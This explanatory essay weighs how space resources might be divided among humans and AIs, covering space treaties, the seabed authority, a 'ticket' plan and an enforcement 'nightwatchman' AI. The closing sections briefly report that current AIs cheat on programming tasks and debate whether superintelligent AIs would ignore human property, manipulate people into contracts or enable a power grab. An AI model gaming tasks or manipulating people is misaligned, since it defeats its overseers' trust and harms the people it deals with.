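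Attempts to extend the rule upwards have failed. In 1976 eight countries on the equator claimed the parts of the geostationary orbit, in which a satellite stays over one spot on the ground, that lie above their territory. Other countries rejected the claim. Farther out, owning the space above a territory makes no sense, because the Earth turns and a line drawn straight up from a house in Quito sweeps around through space every day.

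People could instead divide the frontier in proportion to existing wealth. This would protect the human share of wealth as of the division, but it would leave out people who own nothing. It is also hard to justify, since buying a farm gives a farmer no obvious right to part of a star. And it would give people a strong reason to grab as much as possible before the division.

### Everybody

Common ownership can mean several things, and some of them hardly work. If everybody has to agree before anyone may use a resource, one person can block any use. If everybody may use it freely and nobody may exclude anyone, the result is something like the high seas, which have been overfished. Free use of sunlight would amount to first possession, because a collector blocks the light to whatever is behind it.

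The more promising version gives each person an equal claim, or lets people use the resource if they pay rent to everyone else. Thomas Paine proposed something like this in 1797. He argued that the Earth in its natural state was the common property of the human race, so landowners should pay into a fund that would give everybody £15 at age 21.

The thought experiment rules out taxes, including a charge on present landowners, but charging for a resource that nobody yet owns takes nothing from any owner. A rule that gave every human an equal claim to the frontier would therefore be compatible with perfectly secure property, and humans would initially own all of the frontier.

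Sharing unowned resources among everybody would still require someone to decide who counts. Future people are hard to include because nobody knows how many there will be. AIs are harder to include because they can copy themselves. If each copy counted as a person, a company running 80 billion copies could quickly gain 91 percent of the claims, leaving eight billion humans with the other 9 percent.

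### What space law allows

More than 110 countries, including every major space power, have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The lawyers' course guide *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials* treats it as the cornerstone of space law. The treaty allows every country to explore and use space, with due regard for the interests of others, but no country may claim sovereignty over any of it or appropriate it by "use or occupation". Governments must also authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, so most lawyers think that a company can't own land on the Moon either.

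The treaty doesn't mention what a miner digs up. One reading is that miners can own what they extract, just as people who fish can own their catch even though nobody can own the sea. The United States adopted this reading in November 2015, in a law that James describes as a turning point for the new space economy. The law allows American citizens and companies to own and sell what they extract from asteroids and other bodies in space, but disclaims American sovereignty over the bodies themselves. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws.

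The Moon Agreement of 1979 had already set out the opposite rule, declaring the resources of the Moon and other bodies in the solar system to be the common heritage of mankind. Its members must set up an international system to manage mining when it is about to become feasible, and must share the benefits fairly, with special consideration for poorer countries. Fewer than 20 countries belong to the agreement. The United States, Russia and China are not members, and Saudi Arabia has withdrawn.

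The fishing analogy is reasonable for a few tonnes of lunar ice, but it is harder to apply to a Dyson swarm. A company that dismantled Mercury to build one would own all the material it removed and could say it had never claimed the planet, even though it had left nothing for anyone else to use.

More than 50 countries, but not China or Russia, have signed the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States launched with seven partners in 2020. Signatories agree that extracting resources doesn't inherently amount to national appropriation. They may also announce "safety zones" around their operations, and others should coordinate with them before entering. The zones are meant to be temporary and to prevent accidents, but a permanent mine with a permanent safety zone would look a lot like property. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *One Small Step Memo* (2023),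 the signatories have few ways to resolve conflicting claims to territory, and competition with China and Russia could in the worst case lead to military conflict. The memo recommends that the United States work through the UN's existing guidelines on sustainability in space, because a treaty amendment could take a decade.

A working group in the legal subcommittee of the UN's committee on the peaceful uses of outer space is trying to write common principles on space resources. Its five-year plan ends in 2027. The committee decides by consensus, and the principles would be nonbinding recommendations. *Toward an equitable governance of space resources* (Dede, 2025) finds persistent gaps in the present rules, from Earth orbit to the Moon and beyond. The Open Lunar Foundation's *The Moon* argues for closing them before anyone sets up the first perimeter on the lunar surface, since whoever arrives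 first could set the rules for everybody else.

No treaty specifically restricts collecting sunlight in orbit around the Sun, so it seems to fall under the freedom to use space. A company still owns the panels it launches, but it has no right to the light that reaches them. If a rival put a collector in front, the company could complain only that the rival had failed to show due regard. A country that filled every useful orbit would arguably have appropriated part of space by occupying it. Lawyers have had no reason to settle that question because nobody has come close to doing so.

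People also disagree about whether space is already common property. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* (2025) calls it one of humanity's few remaining commons and accuses rich countries and companies of trying to privatise it. Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) similarly contrasts the 1967 treaty's phrase "the province of all mankind" with decades of American deregulation. On 3 November 2026, President Trump issued a proclamation that used nearly the same phrase, calling space the province of all humans. It also called for "a permanent presence by American citizens" (quoted in Novelly, *Trump calls for space development on election night*, 2026). According to Smith's *Trump Issues “American Declaration of Freedom in Space”* (2026), Scott Pace, who ran the National Space Council in Trump's first term, said the "province" wording fits the treaty but doesn't make space a global commons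 in the legal sense. Smith adds that the proclamation provides no direction or funding.

These laws give an AI no claim of its own. AIs hold property today only through people or companies, so an AI that ran an American mining company could extract platinum, but the platinum would belong to the company and indirectly to its shareholders. Some legal scholars want to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. They use game theory to argue that as long as AIs have no legal rights, humans and AIs will each do best by disabling the other first, even though a fight would badly harm both. If they are right, the safest law for humans would also let AIs claim part of the frontier, unless the rules for first claims excluded them.

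### What happened on the seabed

The one serious trial of common ownership of a frontier is the UN's 1982 convention on the law of the sea, which made the minerals of the deep seabed, beyond any country's waters, the common heritage of mankind. The International Seabed Authority licenses exploration and is supposed to share the proceeds.

Under the convention, a company from a rich country that wants to mine must survey an area big enough for two mines of equal value. The Authority then picks one half and reserves it for poorer countries or for itself. The company doesn't know which half it will get, so it has no reason to hide the good deposits, and the poorer countries get a surveyed site without paying for the survey.

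A Canadian company gained access to reserved areas through subsidiaries that Nauru and Tonga sponsored. The two countries expect some payment, but the rule reserving these areas was supposed to help them do the mining themselves.

The Authority had not agreed on rules for commercial mining by 2025, three decades after the convention took effect. The United States never joined the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law, and the same Canadian company applied within days.

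This is discouraging for anyone who wants a similar authority for space. The seabed rules bind only the countries that accept them, and the countries best able to mine gain the most by staying out. Still, the convention probably helped delay a rush for the seabed, and delay may be very valuable if it leaves time for a better agreement. One researcher has suggested that countries such as France, which have no law on owning space resources, should build on the seabed model instead of copying American law. Another proposal, modeled on how countries coordinate positions in geostationary orbit, would give each state tradable mining rights. It draws on a tested institution, but it comes close to the national appropriation that the 1967 treaty forbids.

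### A ticket for everyone

The most detailed plan for dividing the rest of the universe is a supplement to *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The project labels the supplement "Speculative Analysis" and presents the whole scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it, says in Astral Codex Ten that the team left the space material out of the main text because they worried about how policymakers in Washington would react to a discussion of which auction to use for galaxies.

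In the scenario's epilogue, everybody receives a claim to about one ten-billionth of everything humanity could ever reach in space, which readers call a ticket. People can sell their tickets, though the supplement considers requiring a waiting period first and describes even that as somewhat paternalistic. It also suggests releasing the resources in stages, with 10 percent now, 10 percent in a century, 10 percent in a millennium and so on. Another idea is to reserve 10 percent for people who behaved altruistically. Owners may do what they like with their part of the universe as long as they follow a few universal rules, including bans on slavery and torture. The AI Futures Project admits that advanced AI might have to work out exactly what counts as slavery or torture.

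The plan reduces the incentive to race by giving everyone an equal ticket. If people expected to divide space according to their bargaining power, they would spend the most dangerous years of AI development trying to gain power over one another.

It would also put the whole frontier in human hands at the start. What happened next would depend on who could buy the tickets and at what price. Selling a ticket at a fair price doesn't immediately reduce the seller's share of wealth, because the seller gets money of equal value. The share falls later if the ticket gains value faster than whatever the seller invests the money in, or if the seller spends it.

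Nobody knows what a fair price is. One forum commenter estimated that an average galaxy might sell for the equivalent of between $250 and $25,000 invested in the stock market today. The upper figure is the world's assets, about $500 trillion, divided by the roughly 20 billion galaxies within reach. The lower figure is 1 percent of that, on the theory that a later government would declare any lower-priced sale unfair and reverse it. An equal share is two and a half galaxies per person, which would cost between $625 and $62,500. Someone with $100 billion could therefore buy the shares of 160 million people at the low price, or 1.6 million at the high price.

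A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement made the related point that there may not be enough money on Earth for more than a small minority to sell their tickets. That holds if people value their tickets, but if most would happily take a few hundred dollars, a few buyers could collect a large part of the universe. The same reader worried that religious fundamentalists would get a lot of space. Another commenter answered that dogmatic settlers rarely stay dogmatic in the same way for more than a few centuries, and that agreeing to tolerate one another has worked better than fighting over whose values should win. A further reply cast doubt on the claim that dogmatism fades, because believers could tell their AIs to keep them faithful, and others could then copy the practice.

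The plan depends on an agreement between the United States and China, and a country that expected to get far ahead would have less reason to sign. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to China's is about nine times what it was at the start. The scenario avoids this by confining AI-driven growth to special zones that all sides monitor. If the agreement failed and one country got far ahead, it could ignore everyone else's tickets or never issue them.

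### Shares that nobody can sell

The LessWrong critic who objected that poorer people would die sooner in *AI 2040*'s future would still be grateful for that future, and ranks it among the best few percent of plausible outcomes. But the critic objects to treating a permanent underclass as an acceptable part of it, and has proposed two changes.

One change is to make the tickets non-transferable, so that owners couldn't sell them, borrow against them or grant thousand-year leases on them. The law already treats some things this way. Americans can't sign away their Social Security benefits, and most countries forbid people to sell a kidney.

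The critic bases this warning on Russia, where in 1992 the government gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Prices rose more than twentyfold that year, and many people who needed cash sold their vouchers for a few dollars. Within a decade a small group controlled much of the economy.

The comparison is useful but not exact. Some of Russia's most valuable oil and metals companies went to insiders in rigged auctions in 1995, when the government gave up its stakes for far less than they were worth. A ban on selling vouchers wouldn't have prevented that. People in *AI 2040* receive a dividend that reaches $1.6 million a year, so few would have to sell their galaxies to buy food. They might still sell too cheaply because they don't know what a galaxy is worth, which was a problem in Russia too.

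A ban on sales would protect the human share better than tradable tickets, because no AI could ever buy a person's claim. But someone with a star 500 light years away needs a probe to reach it and machines to use it. If they can't borrow against the star, a company might offer to supply and run everything in exchange for 90 percent of the star's energy for as long as it shines, which is effectively a permanent lease. The critic's ban covers indirect transfers, so somebody would have to examine every contract, and a strict examiner would leave many people with stars they could never afford to visit. The critic expects nearly everyone to find some use for their share, if only by mining it and sending the output home, which is plausible for an asteroid but much less so for another galaxy.

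The other change is to leave most of space unallocated for now. People would first divide everything within 1,000 light years. A later competition or civic process would assign the shell from 1,000 to 2,000 light years, and so on outwards. If stars were evenly spread, that shell would contain seven times as many as the original sphere, so the early winners would hold very little of the total.

A thousand-year delay would put only about one part in five million of the reachable galaxies out of range, because the expansion of the universe carries away about one part in five billion each year. The delay would also allow people to correct mistakes and let people born later take part.

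A reader objected that someone could win the later rounds by cloning themselves or raising huge numbers of loyal descendants. The reader suggested counting clones as one person, and thought that forcing children to be loyal would violate their rights. That might work for exact copies, but it is hard to distinguish a large, affectionate family from one raised to win galaxies.

Staged release poses a more serious problem for the human share, because humans can be fairly sure of getting the frontier only while they still make the rules. If they own 99 percent of the world's wealth now and 1 percent in a thousand years, AIs may well be running the competition for the next shell by then, and win it. Dividing everything at once makes the first distribution permanent, including its injustices, but humans would be the ones dividing it. Staged release is better for equality among people if humans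 keep control, but worse for the human share if they don't. A possible compromise is to reserve the later stages for humans now and decide later which humans get them.

### Renting out the frontier

Humanity could keep the frontier in common and charge people to use it, instead of handing out claims. Economists have long favored charges on natural resources because they don't discourage production. A charge for using sunlight, for example, would not reduce the Sun's output.

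Trammell and Patel point out that a charge on resources can't raise more than the resources earn. Suppose a robot owner can make $100 a year more at a sunny site than at the best free one. The owner would rent the site for $90 a year but leave it empty at $120. Anything above $100 would have to come out of the robots' earnings, which makes it a tax on capital.

Natural resources now earn about 5 percent of world income. Shared equally among everyone, that would come to about $700 per person a year. In an economy a hundred times larger, the same 5 percent would be about $70,000 each, which is plenty to live on in most places but still a twentieth of all income.

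At first the frontier would earn much less than that, because rents stay close to zero while good sites are plentiful. This may last for decades after people have lost their wages. Trammell and Patel expect resources to earn nearly all income eventually. If that happens and people still own the frontier in common, nearly all income will go to them, even if AIs own every machine.

Of the proposals, this one probably does the most for the human share in the long run, without requiring anybody to be a good investor. But people would have to wait for the money, and they might not be willing to. Buyers offer very little for a claim that pays nothing for decades, so a generation that needed income could sell the whole frontier cheaply and leave its grandchildren with nothing. Leases that expire would prevent this if later governments kept renewing them at the market rent.

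Competition between governments could also keep rents low. If one country charges companies for sunlight and another does not, companies will register in the second, just as shipowners register in countries whose rules cost less to follow. Luxembourg passed its space mining law to attract such companies. A rent would therefore work only if nearly every country that can launch a rocket took part, a problem the seabed authority never solved.

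### Enforcing a claim from far away

Even if people agree on how to divide the universe, distance could make the agreement hard to enforce. Someone on Earth who owned a star in the Andromeda galaxy would learn of a trespass more than two million years after it happened, and any police they sent would take at least as long to arrive. Forethought notes that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months, roughly the length of a voyage from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A message to even the nearest star beyond the Sun would take more than four years.

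Whoever controls the neighbouring galaxies could do the policing, but they might prefer to strengthen their own defences and stay out of it. Contracts are also hard to enforce. Forethought imagines that Earl, on Earth, agrees to use some of his resources as Andy, in Andromeda, wishes, and Andy promises to do the same for Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl will keep his side of the bargain for two million years before he finds out.

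Forethought develops a solution that the *AI 2040* supplement suggests in one sentence. Every probe that leaves the solar system would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", an AI that enforces a short list of rules and otherwise leaves people alone. The name comes from Nozick, whose nightwatchman state only protects people and property. The AI would stay stronger than anybody in the colony. It would watch large factories and the creation of new AIs, and it would let no further probe leave without a copy of itself. Its rules would forbid seizing other people's property, destroying the universe and causing suffering on an astronomical scale. It could also limit wasteful races, enforce contracts and perhaps collect taxes for public goods.

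The nightwatchman would enforce whatever division people had made before the probes left. It could protect a ticket for every human against far more capable AIs for billions of years, but if humans held only 1 percent when the probes left, it would protect the other 99 percent just as reliably. Forethought proposes delaying the first probes until people have had time to reflect on the rules, and that delay matters more for the human share than the enforcement does.

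The nightwatchman would also have to work nearly perfectly. If each of 20 billion galaxies had one and they failed independently, even a failure rate of one in a billion would leave about 20 galaxies lawless. If all the nightwatchmen shared one design, a single bug could affect every settlement at once. Varying the designs would avoid this, but each new design would raise the chance that at least one is bad.

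People could update the rules by sending messages, at least until the expansion of the universe carried the furthest colonies out of contact. Updating would need to be hard enough that nobody could change the rules for their own benefit, but easy enough that the universe wasn't stuck with the moral opinions of whoever wrote them. No government today deserves this kind of power, and nobody yet knows how to build an AI that deserves it. Forethought would probably oppose the plan altogether unless engineers could give strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only the narrow rules.

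### Whether the planning assumes too much

A LessWrong essay about owning galaxies dismisses nearly all of this as a failure of imagination. It argues that people who expect to trade AI shares for galaxies are picturing the present system with larger fortunes. Property rights are entries in government databases, and they last only as long as somebody powerful defends them. The Aztecs, for example, lost their gold to the Spanish. A superintelligence that could keep the universe would have little reason to give it to humans. A group of AIs might agree to respect one another's property, but humans wouldn't be parties to that agreement, and the AIs could ignore their claims much as people ignore the territory a dog marks on a tree. An AI that really cared about humanity would still have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived.

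Scott Alexander replied in the comments that he was defending this future only as one of several possibilities. He agreed that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned, but said an aligned AI would not necessarily redistribute all wealth. Companies now train AIs to follow a written specification, which roughly describes how a good remote worker should behave, such as by serving users well and obeying the law. Alexander thinks there may be little time to change that approach before superintelligence arrives. Policymakers would then ask their obedient AIs how to get through the transition safely. The people in charge would mostly be rich and attached to the existing order, and a revolution would be as hard to organise as usual, so money might remain in use.

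One answer was that today's AIs don't follow their specifications, since they cheat on programming tasks. Alexander conceded that they are not fully aligned, but said if people survive, it may be because companies kept trying this kind of alignment until it worked. Others thought a company's chief executive could quietly change the specification to seize power. Alexander replied that this would need the help of a skilled alignment team, which might well refuse, and that the plotters would have to keep it secret for months.

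Another commenter offered a middle position, in which a small group controls a superintelligence, disagrees about what to do with it, and settles the disagreement by dividing the universe among its members. Each member gets an AI that obeys them within their own share. This would be a kind of ownership, but current shareholders would have no particular claim to it, nor would anyone else outside the group.

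Much of the essay's argument concerns theft, which the assumption of secure property sets aside. Even with secure property, though, the author expects an advanced AI to find ways to get people to sign away what they own in legal contracts, because humans would be hopelessly outmatched as trading partners. Loyal AI advisers might prevent that, and so might shares that nobody can sell.

Alexander's reply also works better for existing wealth than for the frontier. If institutions carry on out of inertia, people keep their houses, shares and bank accounts. But inertia can't give anyone a galaxy, because nobody owns one now, and the treaty that most countries have signed forbids them to claim one. Zvi Mowshowitz asks in *Dos Capital* why anybody should expect property rights to hold for galaxies when they have often failed on Earth. No such rights exist yet, so somebody would have to create them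 at a time when the countries and companies with the most to gain could also act alone.
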